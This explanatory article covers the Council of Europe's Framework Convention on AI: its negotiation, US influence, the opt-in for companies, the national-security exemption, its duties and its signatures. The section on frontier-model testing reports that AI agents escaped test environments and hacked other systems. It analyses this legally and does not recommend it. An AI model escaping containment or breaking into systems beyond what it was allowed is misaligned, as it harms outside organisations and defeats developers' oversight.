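# The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the first AI treaty

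## The committee and how it came to write a treaty

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) was the Council of Europe body that negotiated the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), requires the states that join it to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. The committee then wrote HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing the risks of AI systems, and its mandate ended in December 2025. On 23 October 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, the European Union's, and was not in force.

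### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries are members. The EU can pass regulations that apply directly in its member states, such as its AI Act of 2024. The Council of Europe works through treaties, which bind only the states that choose to join them. Its best known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers or their deputies, makes the organisation's decisions.

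Countries outside Europe can join many of these treaties too. Under the usual procedure, described in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), the Committee of Ministers invites a non-member state once the existing Parties have agreed unanimously. Officials most often cite the precedent of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which had 64 Parties in 2020 and 66 a year later. Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) pointed out that the convention's Parties include the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. All four sent delegations to the AI talks.

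A Council of Europe treaty takes effect in stages. Adoption by the Committee of Ministers settles the wording but binds no state. A state signs to signal that it means to join. It becomes a Party when it ratifies, and its obligations begin once the treaty is in force. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the AI negotiations, explains in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this treaty enters into force three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. No state has a duty to ratify, even if it voted for the text or signed it, and the 2020 study listed this as a drawback of the whole approach.

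A framework convention has the same legal force as any other treaty but prescribes less. It commits states to broad principles and lets each state choose the laws and measures to carry them out, whereas an ordinary convention regulates its subject in fairly concrete terms, typically by creating rights and obligations. Ratifying a framework convention therefore does not by itself give a person a right to invoke in court; the state has to legislate first. The Parties can add detailed protocols later, but each protocol must be ratified separately.

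### Why a new treaty

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Worries about discrimination, surveillance and interference in elections partly motivated the decision. CAHAI adopted its feasibility study in December 2020. The study's chapter on legal form compares three options.

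One option was to amend existing treaties. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have affirmed new rights in the strongest possible way. But CAHAI thought it poorly suited to specific requirements, and it would have sent technical disputes to an already overloaded court. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, already had a working network of national regulators. However, it covers only the processing of personal data, and states had finished revising it as recently as 2018. Amending several treaties at once would have filled more of the gaps, but it would have taken a long time while AI systems spread quickly.

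Voluntary principles were the easiest route, and many already existed. CAHAI granted that they are flexible, quick to apply and easy to revise. But it objected that voluntary and ethics-based schemes lack effective enforcement and accountability, so they could not protect human rights, democracy or the rule of law on their own. It still wanted them as a supplement, for example as guidance for particular sectors.

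That left a new treaty, about which CAHAI also had doubts. If the rules were too rigid, states might refuse to join, or might join and hold back useful research. A framework convention was one way to avoid this. The 2020 document recommended "a convention or framework convention", combined with other binding or non-binding instruments for particular sectors. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study of the negotiations based partly on interviews with participants, describes the document as making the case for a framework convention, but the document left both options open. CAHAI also warned that without support from countries outside Europe, even a binding text could further fragment AI rules.

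In spring 2021 CAHAI put the main questions to governments, companies, civil society groups and academics. Hoxtell reports broad support for a binding instrument, but disagreement over whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong the monitoring should be. Some respondents, particularly from business and the technical community, feared that uniform rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) reports that 234 of the 260 submissions came from European organisations. The consultation is therefore weak evidence of demand outside Europe.

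CAHAI's last paper, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2022), dates from the committee's final meeting in December 2021. In it, CAHAI recommended a binding "transversal" (cross-sector) instrument covering both public bodies and companies. Requirements would increase with a system's risk, and states could ban or suspend uses that pose an unacceptable risk. CAHAI singled out some biometric systems, especially those that lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring that decides who gets essential services. It also favoured giving individuals some direct rights, including human review of official decisions that an AI system makes or informs. CAHAI left out national defence because the Council of Europe's statute excludes it.

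In the paper, CAHAI also recommended drafting the treaty so that states outside Europe could easily join. It reasoned that the companies and researchers involved work across borders, so a treaty confined to Europe would be less effective and would not give them a level playing field. Wide membership was hard to reconcile with the detailed rights and prohibitions in the same paper, and CAHAI left that problem to its successor.

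### The CAI and its chair

The Committee of Ministers set up the successor, the CAI, for 2022 to 2024 and later extended it to the end of 2025. On 30 June 2022 the ministers told it to proceed "speedily" with a binding convention or framework convention. The text was to focus on general common principles, be conducive to innovation and be open to non-member states. These instructions already leaned towards a short, general treaty.

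Only the 46 member states could vote, with one vote each. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists the others entitled to attend. The EU, international organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO, and non-member states took part without votes of their own. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2022) counted six non-member states in September 2022, and there were eleven by the end of the negotiations. Civil society groups, companies and academic bodies had observer status. Schneider counts more than 70 representatives from outside government and says they could propose wording until the last day, though from September 2022 a closed drafting group of potential Parties prepared the text.

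Schneider, an ambassador at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, chaired the committee from April 2022 to September 2024. Hoxtell quotes his position that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", anchored in shared values but with room for each state to fit the obligations to its own legal system. Schneider later said the purpose was to make sure that the protection people already had would also hold when AI was involved, without creating new substantive rights or weakening existing ones.

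At a panel in June 2024, recorded in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), Schneider recalled hard arguments over whether to write a European convention, built on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court, or a text that could attract countries on other continents. Critics in the press had accused him of being too accommodating to non-Europeans. He answered that most AI systems come from countries outside the EU, many of them outside Europe. Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked at the same panel what the treaty's binding form adds if states may carry it out as they like, perhaps even through company self-regulation. Canada's chief negotiator, David Fairchild, replied that half a loaf was better than none and that later protocols could improve the text. That is a fair defence of a first step, but it depends on the Parties continuing to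 strengthen the treaty.

### Ten meetings and the EU's calendar

The committee negotiated the treaty in ten plenary meetings. The dates below come from the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, and the sequence of drafts comes from Digital Watch.

| Meeting | Dates | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–6 April 2022 | Election of the chair and bureau |
| 2 | 21–23 September 2022 | Preliminary discussion of the "zero draft" |
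| 3 | 11–13 January 2023 | Start of negotiations with an EU mandate in place |
| 4 | 1–3 February 2023 | Release of the revised zero draft |
| 5 and 6 | 19–21 April and 31 May–2 June 2023 | First reading, leading to the consolidated draft of July 2023 |
| 7 and 8 | 24–26 October and 5–8 December 2023 | Second reading and release of the resulting draft |
| 9 and 10 | 23–26 January and 11–14 March 2024 | Third reading and agreement on the text |

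Schneider circulated the zero draft, a first text for discussion, on 30 June 2022. It turned most of CAHAI's ideas into treaty language, including a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system and a right to human review. But when the committee met to discuss it that September, more than half of the voting members could not take a position.

The reason was the AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed in April 2021 and which the European Parliament and the EU's member governments were still negotiating. Under the EU's founding treaties, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), sent to the governments in August, points to a "very significant overlap" between the zero draft and the Act. The Commission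 therefore asked for authority to negotiate on the Union's behalf. It also wanted a clause allowing EU countries to keep applying EU law among themselves.

According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the EU delegation told the September meeting that neither the Commission nor the 27 member states could state official positions on the draft until they had a mandate. Until then, they could only ask questions. The committee postponed a plenary planned for 23 to 25 November until January. The EU governments approved the mandate on 21 November 2022.

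Civil society observers objected strongly. In a joint statement published by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), they argued that the two projects had different purposes, since the ministries working on the AI Act dealt mainly with the internal market, while those working on the treaty were responsible for fundamental rights. Global Partners Digital added that countries outside the EU, which the Act would largely not cover, would have to wait longer for any binding rules.

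The official record gives only a legal reason for the delay. Hoxtell, relying on two interviews, writes that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate. The two accounts are compatible, since a negotiator without authority has good reason to delay. The postponement itself lasted less than two months, but its effect on the work was probably larger, because Hoxtell dates the start of serious negotiation to spring 2023, a year after the first meeting. The committee's terms of reference called for a draft by 15 November 2023, and the committee reached agreement four months later.

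The AI Act continued to shape the talks after the mandate arrived. The Commission's position on national security stayed unclear until EU governments had settled the same point in the Act. Mario Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, told the EuroDIG panel that there would have been no Convention without the Act. EU countries could accept general principles in the treaty because they had detailed rules of their own on the way, and some governments without national AI laws would not sign up to anything more specific. Fairchild disagreed, saying that Canada had no interest in a European body of law and that an international treaty did not need one as its foundation. He is right as a matter of law, but EU countries held 27 of the 46 votes, and it is hard to see how the committee could have finished without following their timetable.

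The CAI agreed on the text on 14 March 2024. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, endorsed it in April but criticised its looser treatment of private companies. The vote was 66 to none, according to the article *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May. The EU completed the AI Act the following month, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024) describes the treaty as fully compatible with the Act. The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

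Two weeks later, at its eleventh plenary, the committee elected Hernández Ramos, a professor of constitutional law at the Complutense University of Madrid, to succeed Schneider. Schneider stayed on as vice-chair. The treaty was finished, and the committee's main task was now HUDERIA. The committee met three more times, the last in November 2025, before its mandate expired at the end of that year and a new steering committee, CDNET, took over.

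## How the United States and other non-members shaped the text

The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiation. Seven were from the Americas: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay. The other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The United States in particular greatly influenced how the committee worked and what the treaty requires of companies, although it had no vote.

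### Influence without a vote

The non-members had leverage because the other negotiators wanted their signatures. In Swissinfo's early 2024 report *AI regulation*, Schneider argued that Europe would remain a "closed club" unless the countries with the largest AI industries joined. Swissinfo objected that the committee's terms of reference called only for a global view of the subject, not for as many signatories as possible. Schneider replied that the negotiating governments themselves wanted wide membership.

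Hoxtell lists the European Commission and eight EU countries, including Germany, France and Spain, as preferring broad participation to an ambitious text that few states would join. The AI Act was on the way, so they gave up little at home by accepting a weaker treaty. The US, by contrast, could credibly threaten to stay out of the treaty.

The Biden administration wanted a treaty. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, US officials hoped democracies would agree on how governments should and should not use AI, partly as a counterweight to China. But Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the administration could act only within existing statutes. US negotiators therefore favoured high-level principles and a treaty limited to the public sector.

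### The closed drafting group

The closed drafting group became controversial in January 2023, when the news site Euractiv reported that the US had requested it to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also relays a claim by Euractiv's anonymous sources that the committee had never formally decided on the proposal, and that the Council of Europe's secretariat, under US pressure, had recorded it in the minutes as a decision.

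Governments told Hoxtell that leaks had complicated the talks, and that a smaller group would work faster and speak more candidly. Schneider similarly told Swissinfo that delegates needed a setting where they could compromise and still convince their governments that they had fought hard.

Some other governments, like the US, wanted the treaty drafted behind closed doors. Hoxtell's interviewees recalled that the Commission at first favoured open drafting but gave way after some EU countries sided with the UK and the US. One of these interviewees represented the Commission and had an interest in giving this account, but another came from civil society.

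Critics objected that the committee's mandate called for meaningful participation by civil society. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy called the exclusion a "red flag", and Swissinfo noted that civil society had taken part in negotiating the Council of Europe's data protection convention. Confidentiality also made it harder for observers to consult their members. In ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), a group of organisations complained that the governments had also excluded the Council of Europe's own participants.

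One of those was the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur on the treaty, the Icelandic politician Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir. She could speak at plenary meetings but could not attend the drafting sessions. Ævarsdóttir (2024) recounts in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the drafting group settled the treaty's scope at the last stage and left the plenary no time for meaningful debate. This is the most serious of the objections because it concerns the provision observers cared about most.

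Observers kept some influence. They commented on drafts, often at short notice, and repeated their points in plenary to make sure delegates heard them. Hoxtell credits civil society with helping to secure the duty to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with language on environmental assessments in the Explanatory Report, the Convention's official commentary. Civil society also supported articles on protecting whistleblowers and preserving health, which were still in the December 2023 draft but are not in the final text.

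The closed group also excluded companies, but they had less at stake. Hoxtell reports that business observers realised early that the treaty would not impose direct obligations on them, and their attendance dropped considerably after July 2023.

### Opt-in or opt-out for companies

The longest dispute was over private actors, meaning companies and other non-state bodies that develop or use AI. Everyone accepted that the treaty should cover public authorities and any company acting on their behalf, but they disagreed about all other private activity.

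The United States wanted the treaty to cover private activity unrelated to the state only for Parties that opted in. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023) quotes the proposal that US delegates presented at the plenary meeting around the beginning of June 2023. Under this proposal, the treaty would apply to AI systems used by or for the state, and any Party could declare how much further it wished to go. A Party that made no declaration would have no obligations concerning other private activity.

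Canada, Japan and the UK backed this model. The UK, unlike the other two, is a voting member of the Council of Europe. According to Swissinfo, these governments argued that human rights conventions traditionally protect people from the state, not from private individuals. Rotenberg answered that with AI the greatest threat comes from private companies. Switzerland also favoured the opt-in.

The EU preferred an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies by default and a state could exempt them by declaration. In the version Swissinfo describes, the exemption would be temporary, with a review after a few years. Commission officials told Hoxtell that the treaty had to make clear that both companies and governments have responsibilities. This approach also matched the EU's AI Act, which regulates both.

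Either model would have let the US leave its companies out, but the defaults differed. An opt-out would have required Washington to exempt its companies openly from a human rights treaty, while an opt-in would have let it leave them out by saying nothing. Civil society groups objected in a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, which Ævarsdóttir quotes. They argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with US law, the US should take an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards.

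Blinken also heard from Congress and from industry. In an October 2023 letter, Representative Sara Jacobs and several colleagues asked him for a treaty covering both the public and private sectors and for full participation by civil society. They reminded him that the administration had called companies' voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2023).

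On 24 January 2024, while the committee was meeting in Strasbourg, the industry associations SIIA, the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance wrote a letter opposing any binding standards for private industry (SIIA, 2024). They argued that Congress and the states were still debating hundreds of AI bills, and that the US would be "relinquishing" its authority to an unelected European body. They also pointed to the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which five of the six companies singled out for regulation were American.

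The timing argument had some merit, since US negotiators had no domestic law to work from. The argument about authority was much weaker, because the treaty could bind the US only if the US ratified it, and even then Congress would choose the measures. The Digital Markets Act is a law of the EU, not of the Council of Europe.

The January meeting ended in deadlock. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. The drafting group did not find a compromise until the final session in March.

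The table compares the main proposals with the result. Options A, B and C come from the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December.

| Proposal | What it would have required for private actors |
|---|---|
| US opt-in, June 2023 | Nothing, unless a Party chose to extend the treaty to them |
| Option A, December 2023 | The same obligations as for public authorities |
| Option B, December 2023 | "Appropriate steps" by each Party to realise the treaty's aims |
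| Option C, December 2023 | Coverage in principle, but a duty only to address risks "progressively" |
| EU opt-out, early 2024 | The same obligations as for public authorities, unless a Party exempted them |
| Final Article 3(1)(b) | A duty to address risks, by applying the treaty's obligations or by "other appropriate measures" |

Under the final text, each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from private activity in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. Each Party must also submit a declaration of whether it will do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI, which contain most of the treaty's substance, or by taking other appropriate measures. It may change its declaration at any time.

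Hoxtell's conclusion that the opt-in approach prevailed is fair for Chapters II to VI, which bind a Party in relation to companies only if it chooses them, but misleading for Article 3(1)(b) as a whole. The US proposal of June 2023 would have let a state ignore private-sector risks altogether. Article 3(1)(b) forbids this and also requires each Party to declare its choice and report on it to the Conference of the Parties, the body that will monitor the treaty's implementation. The result is closest to Option B with a declaration added. The Commission obtained the declaration requirement, and the US avoided having to call its choice an exemption.

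The extent of the remaining duty is much less clear. The treaty does not define "other appropriate measures", and a government could argue that guidance or voluntary commitments from companies were enough. The Conference of the Parties can make recommendations, but they are not legally binding.

The declarations made so far show the range of choices. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's treaty record, listed three on 23 October 2026:

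- **Norway**, when it signed in September 2024, declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- **Ukraine**, when it signed in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify any.
- **The EU**, when it ratified in May 2026, declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors by implementing the AI Act, adding that other EU laws may contribute.

The EU's declaration formally goes further than Ukraine's, but it relies mainly on rules that companies in the EU already had to follow, so its practical effect depends largely on how well the EU enforces the Act.

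In its opinion of April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly wrote that treating the private sector differently "creates a significant loophole", because private bodies develop and deploy many AI systems. It added that the arrangement makes obligations hard to predict and conflicts with states' duty, under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, to protect people from abuses by private actors. Ævarsdóttir called the system "à la carte". She would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions but proposed no amendment on this point because she thought it unrealistic to reopen the talks. The Assembly instead urged all member states to apply the treaty fully to companies, which one member, Ukraine, has not done.

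The negotiators replied in the Explanatory Report that addressing risks requires legislative, administrative or other measures, not just acknowledging them, according to the passages that Ævarsdóttir quotes. They also expected that states not applying the full obligations to companies would develop their approaches over time. This answers the charge that companies escape the treaty entirely, but not the complaint about predictability, since the commentary is not binding and sets no minimum. The gap probably matters most outside Europe, because Council of Europe members remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights whichever option they choose, while the US, Canada and Japan are not parties to it.

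### National security

The US and the EU appear to have swapped roles on national security. Hoxtell's interviewees said the US wanted the treaty to cover AI used for national security and the EU did not. US officials reasoned that any government might one day apply to join, and that if the treaty covered national security, a state such as China could not become a Party without accepting limits on the uses of AI that most worried those officials. They also thought democracies would set a poor example by exempting themselves.

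The European Commission had no mandate to include national security in the treaty. EU countries regard it as their own responsibility under the EU treaties, and they had insisted on removing it from the AI Act. The US eventually accepted that they would not change their position.

Other accounts support the EU part of this story. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, written in early 2024, attributes the security exemptions to the Commission's effort to align the treaty with the AI Act. There is less evidence about the US. Euractiv reported in June 2023 that countries were discussing a wider exemption but did not say who wanted it, and the December draft lists four versions of the clause without naming their sponsors. None of this contradicts Hoxtell, but the claim that the US argued for coverage rests on a few interviews given a year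 or more after the talks ended.

The final clause is broader than three of the four versions in that draft, which were limited to "essential" national security interests, or to measures necessary to protect them, and applied only "if" the activities complied with international law. The adopted wording, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, drops "essential". A Party need not apply the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and the condition that they comply with international law is replaced by an assumption, "the understanding" that they are consistent with it. Hoxtell nevertheless counts the reference to international law as a success for civil society, which had feared an exemption without one.

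The Explanatory Report specifies that the treaty covers law enforcement as long as national security interests are not at stake. A separate paragraph of the treaty excludes national defence.

Ævarsdóttir could accept a compromise on companies but not the national security exemption. She pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights already applies to security measures, which must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. Convention 108+, the data protection treaty, also covers security agencies, with limited exceptions. She proposed keeping security and defence uses of AI within the AI treaty's scope and letting states restrict its application only where national security or defence made it necessary. The ministers kept the exemption. States' existing human rights obligations still apply to their security services, but states do not have to apply the treaty's AI-specific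 safeguards to those services or report on how they use the exemption.

### The charge against the chair

Some participants blamed Schneider for the concessions to the United States. Swissinfo quotes a Euractiv report in which unnamed sources claimed that the chair and the secretariat "were not neutral" and had promoted the arguments of the US and other observers while setting aside opposing ones. Euractiv also suggested a national motive, since a successful treaty might help Alain Berset, a former Swiss minister who was then a leading candidate for Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

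Schneider called the accusation unfair. "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention," he told Swissinfo. He described himself as a moderator who was not allowed to express his own opinion, and said he would rather include a hopeless proposal in the draft than leave it out. He also said that he and Berset had spoken two or three times in 13 years.

The published drafts fit his account reasonably well. Full coverage of companies was still an option in December 2023, and the version prepared for the last plenary included opt-out clauses. His own country's support for the opt-in did make him easier to accuse of bias. The secretariat is harder to clear of that charge, given the claim about the minutes and another anonymous claim, reported by Euractiv, that it hoped for US money to promote the treaty. But the EU countries had the votes to resist and chose wide membership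 instead, so a biased chair is not needed to explain the outcome.

### Signature without ratification

The US, the UK and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. These were the five governments that had reportedly threatened to stay out, so the compromise achieved its immediate purpose.

US ratification was always doubtful because it requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and it became very unlikely after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration rescinded the executive order on AI that had matched the US negotiating position. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive" regulation of technology, Worldcrunch reports. The White House later announced that the US would leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN's framework convention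 on climate change, according to Telegraph.ng's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty*. Hoxtell, citing a government participant in the talks, considers it "highly unlikely" that the US will ratify under Trump.

On 23 October 2026 Overheid.nl still listed the US as a signatory. Of the ten other non-member states that had negotiated the text, only Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay had signed it, and none of the eleven had ratified it.

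## What the treaty requires and who has joined it

The Convention places duties on states, not directly on the agencies and companies that build or use AI. Many of its obligations require each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), existing laws can be enough, and guidance, industry agreements and other non-binding measures can also count. A state with strong human rights and data protection laws may therefore have to change little.

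### AI systems and their lifecycle

The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input what decision, recommendation, prediction or text to produce. The drafters took this definition from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023. The definition excludes simpler software that only follows rules people have written, such as a program that checks whether an applicant's income is below a fixed limit.

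The treaty applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems. The drafters meant this to cover all stages, whoever carries them out, from design and planning through data collection, development, testing, supply, deployment and operation to retirement. They kept the list of stages open so that the treaty would still fit later technology. However, the treaty covers an activity only if it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A system that predicts when a factory pump needs servicing would normally fall outside the treaty.

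### Firm duties and softer ones

Articles 4 and 5 set out general duties on human rights and democracy, and Articles 7 to 13 contain seven principles. Later articles cover remedies, safeguards, risk assessment and oversight. Almost every article uses "shall", so the strength of a duty depends on the words that follow.

| Article | What each Party must do | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Human rights | Ensure that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations | Firm |
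| 5. Democracy and the rule of law | Protect democratic institutions, the courts and public debate | Softened: "seek to ensure", "seek to protect" |
| 7. Dignity and autonomy | Respect both in AI activities | Firm but very general |
| 8. Transparency and oversight | Ensure adequate requirements, including on identifying AI-generated content | Firm, but "tailored" to context and risk |
| 9. Accountability | Ensure responsibility for adverse impacts | Firm |
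| 10. Equality | Uphold the ban on discrimination and work to overcome inequalities | Partly softened: "with a view to ensuring" |
| 11. Privacy | Protect privacy and personal data | Firm |
| 12. Reliability | Promote reliable systems and trust in their outputs | Softened: "as appropriate" |
| 13. Safe innovation | Enable supervised environments for testing | Weakest: "called upon", "as appropriate" |
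| 14. Remedies | Make effective remedies available for human rights violations | Limited to remedies its international obligations already require |
| 15(1). Safeguards | Ensure procedural guarantees where AI significantly affects human rights | Firm above that threshold |
| 15(2). Notice | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Softened: "seek to ensure", "as appropriate" |
| 16(1). Risk management | Identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | Firm |
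| 16(4). Bans | Assess whether some uses need a ban or moratorium | Firm duty to assess, no duty to ban |
| 26. Oversight | Establish or designate independent oversight | Firm |

A phrase such as "as appropriate" makes a breach much harder to show, though the duty is still binding because states must carry out treaties in good faith. The firm duties in Articles 4, 9 and 11 largely repeat what human rights and data protection law already requires, while some of the duties most specific to AI are weaker. For example, the drafters expected the duty to give notice to apply to a chatbot on a government website, but not to a police system whose purpose the notice would defeat. They also made the labelling of AI-generated content depend on whether techniques such as watermarking are available and work.

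### Risk assessment and bans

Article 16 probably contains the most important new duty. Each Party must have measures to manage the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must account for how severe and likely the harm is, apply repeatedly over a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Consulting the people affected and testing a system before its first use are required only "where appropriate".

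States can assess risk in many ways. A government can set risk categories in law, require organisations to assess the AI systems they run, or limit assessments to certain types of system. It can also use the committee's own HUDERIA method. The drafters wanted assessors to consider how long a harm would last and whether it would be reversible, and allowed them to take account of a system's benefits to society.

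The wording is weaker for harm that has already occurred. Parties must have measures that "seek to ensure" that adverse impacts "are adequately addressed", so they must try to address the harm but are not required to succeed.

The provision on bans is even weaker. CAHAI had named mass biometric surveillance and some social scoring as candidates for a ban, but the Convention lists no practices. Each Party decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and then whether to ban them or take some other measure. A government that considered the question and banned nothing could still comply. The drafters advised governments to reserve bans for unacceptable risks and to review each ban regularly so that they could lift it later.

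### A refused benefit claim

Suppose a city's welfare office uses an AI system to score benefit claims, and an official refuses a woman's claim after seeing her low score. The office is a public authority, so the Convention applies in full, including to any contractor that runs the system for it. The drafters listed distributing welfare benefits as one of the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations.

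Before the office starts using the system, the state must have measures to find and reduce its risks. The system might have learned from past decisions that disadvantaged some group, or officials might accept its scores without question, a tendency the drafters called automation bias. The state must also protect claimants' data and make sure that someone is accountable if the system causes harm.

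Article 14 becomes the most useful provision once the office has refused the claim. The state must ensure that the office documents relevant information about the system, gives it to the bodies entitled to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", passes it on to the claimant. The information must be enough for her to contest the decision and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. It might include a list of the factors the system takes into account. She must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

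Article 15 adds procedural guarantees. The Explanatory Report gives the example of human review, before or after the decision, by someone with the competence and authority to carry it out. The 2022 zero draft had made human review a right, but it now appears only in this non-binding commentary, so a claimant can insist on it only if other law provides that right.

Her protection also depends on two thresholds, which each Party interprets for itself. The system must significantly affect human rights, and it must have made or "substantially informed" the decision. An office could argue that the official barely looked at the score. A state could also deny that a refused benefit involves a human right, particularly if, like the United States, it has never ratified the UN covenant that recognises a right to social security.

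Article 33 gives federal states a further way to limit their duties. They may reserve the right to respect the division of powers between central and regional government. If a region ran the benefit system under its own powers, the central government might only have to recommend the treaty's provisions to the region.

The claimant could not take a case to an international court under the AI treaty. In a Council of Europe country, she could apply to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts, but she would have to show a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights.

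### A frontier model in internal testing

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". A developer loses the exemption if its testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. No court or other body has ruled on how Article 3(3) would apply to such a case, so any answer is only an interpretation of the text.

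A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that a company is still testing internally probably counts as not yet available for use, because the drafters listed testing and making a system available as separate activities. This is less clear if the company's staff already use the model for everyday work, since the text does not specify who must have access.

Tests in a sealed environment should stay exempt. But if an agent can reach the internet and break into another organisation's computers, the exemption would probably not apply, because the agent could expose personal data or disable a service that people depend on. The text requires only the potential for interference, so nobody would have to prove that the hack had harmed someone.

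The developer could reply that almost any test of a capable agent carries some risk of escape, so a strict reading would leave little of the exemption. This argument has some merit and is a reason to keep tests with sound containment exempt. The developer could also argue that the exemption depends on how it "undertook" the test, and that it never planned for the agent to escape. This argument is weaker, because containment is part of how a developer runs a test, and an escape is good evidence that the containment was inadequate.

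Losing the exemption would bring the testing within the state's duty to address risks from private actors, but it would not make the company liable under the Convention. How far the EU would go is uncertain. In the declaration recorded in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, the EU undertook to apply Chapters II to VI to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. That list does not mention development or testing. The United States, where both companies are based, has not ratified the treaty.

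The Convention also partly covers exempt research. Parties must, as appropriate, exchange information about significant risks that arise in research. Once a developer releases a system, the system's design and development must in principle comply as well. The exemption therefore matters most for models a company never releases.

### Enforcement

Each Party must assign one or more bodies to oversee compliance. Article 26 requires these bodies to work independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources they need. A state can choose an existing data protection authority or human rights institution. The drafters also accepted oversight units inside government bodies, provided they are sufficiently independent of the officials they oversee.

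Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference consists of the Parties' representatives and has no fixed meeting schedule. It can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty, which Parties should consider in good faith. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A Party can leave the treaty with a few months' notice.

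The Convention has no court of its own, no fines and no procedure for individual complaints. When the first states signed, Computer Weekly reported that commentators had criticised it for lacking enforcement mechanisms, which is accurate at the international level. Within each country, enforcement depends on the oversight body's powers and on the national courts, so the treaty will probably have the least effect where these are already weak.

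### New duties without new rights

Critics also object that the Convention creates no new rights. The Explanatory Report confirms that no provision "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". On this view the treaty adds little, because the refused claimant could already rely on laws against discrimination and on her right to a fair procedure.

Those rights are hard to use if she does not know that the office used an AI system or cannot find out how it reached her score. The Convention gives courts a standard for such cases, so a judge could ask whether the office assessed the risks, kept proper records and told the claimant enough to contest the refusal. The treaty creates no new rights for individuals, but it does add duties for states, and its drafters described those in Articles 14 and 15 as "specific new obligations".

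The standard could also have some influence in states that do not ratify it. The European Court of Human Rights takes other treaties into account when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008) it held that the state concerned need not have ratified them. Whether it will use the AI Convention this way is unknown. The reply to the critics is convincing for documentation and risk assessment, where the text is fairly specific, but much less so for principles such as dignity, which give a judge little guidance beyond existing law.

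### Signatures and ratifications

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026, and the Treaty Database showed the same number on 23 October. The signatories were 15 Council of Europe members, five non-member states and the EU.

| Date of signature | Council of Europe members | Others |
|---|---|---|
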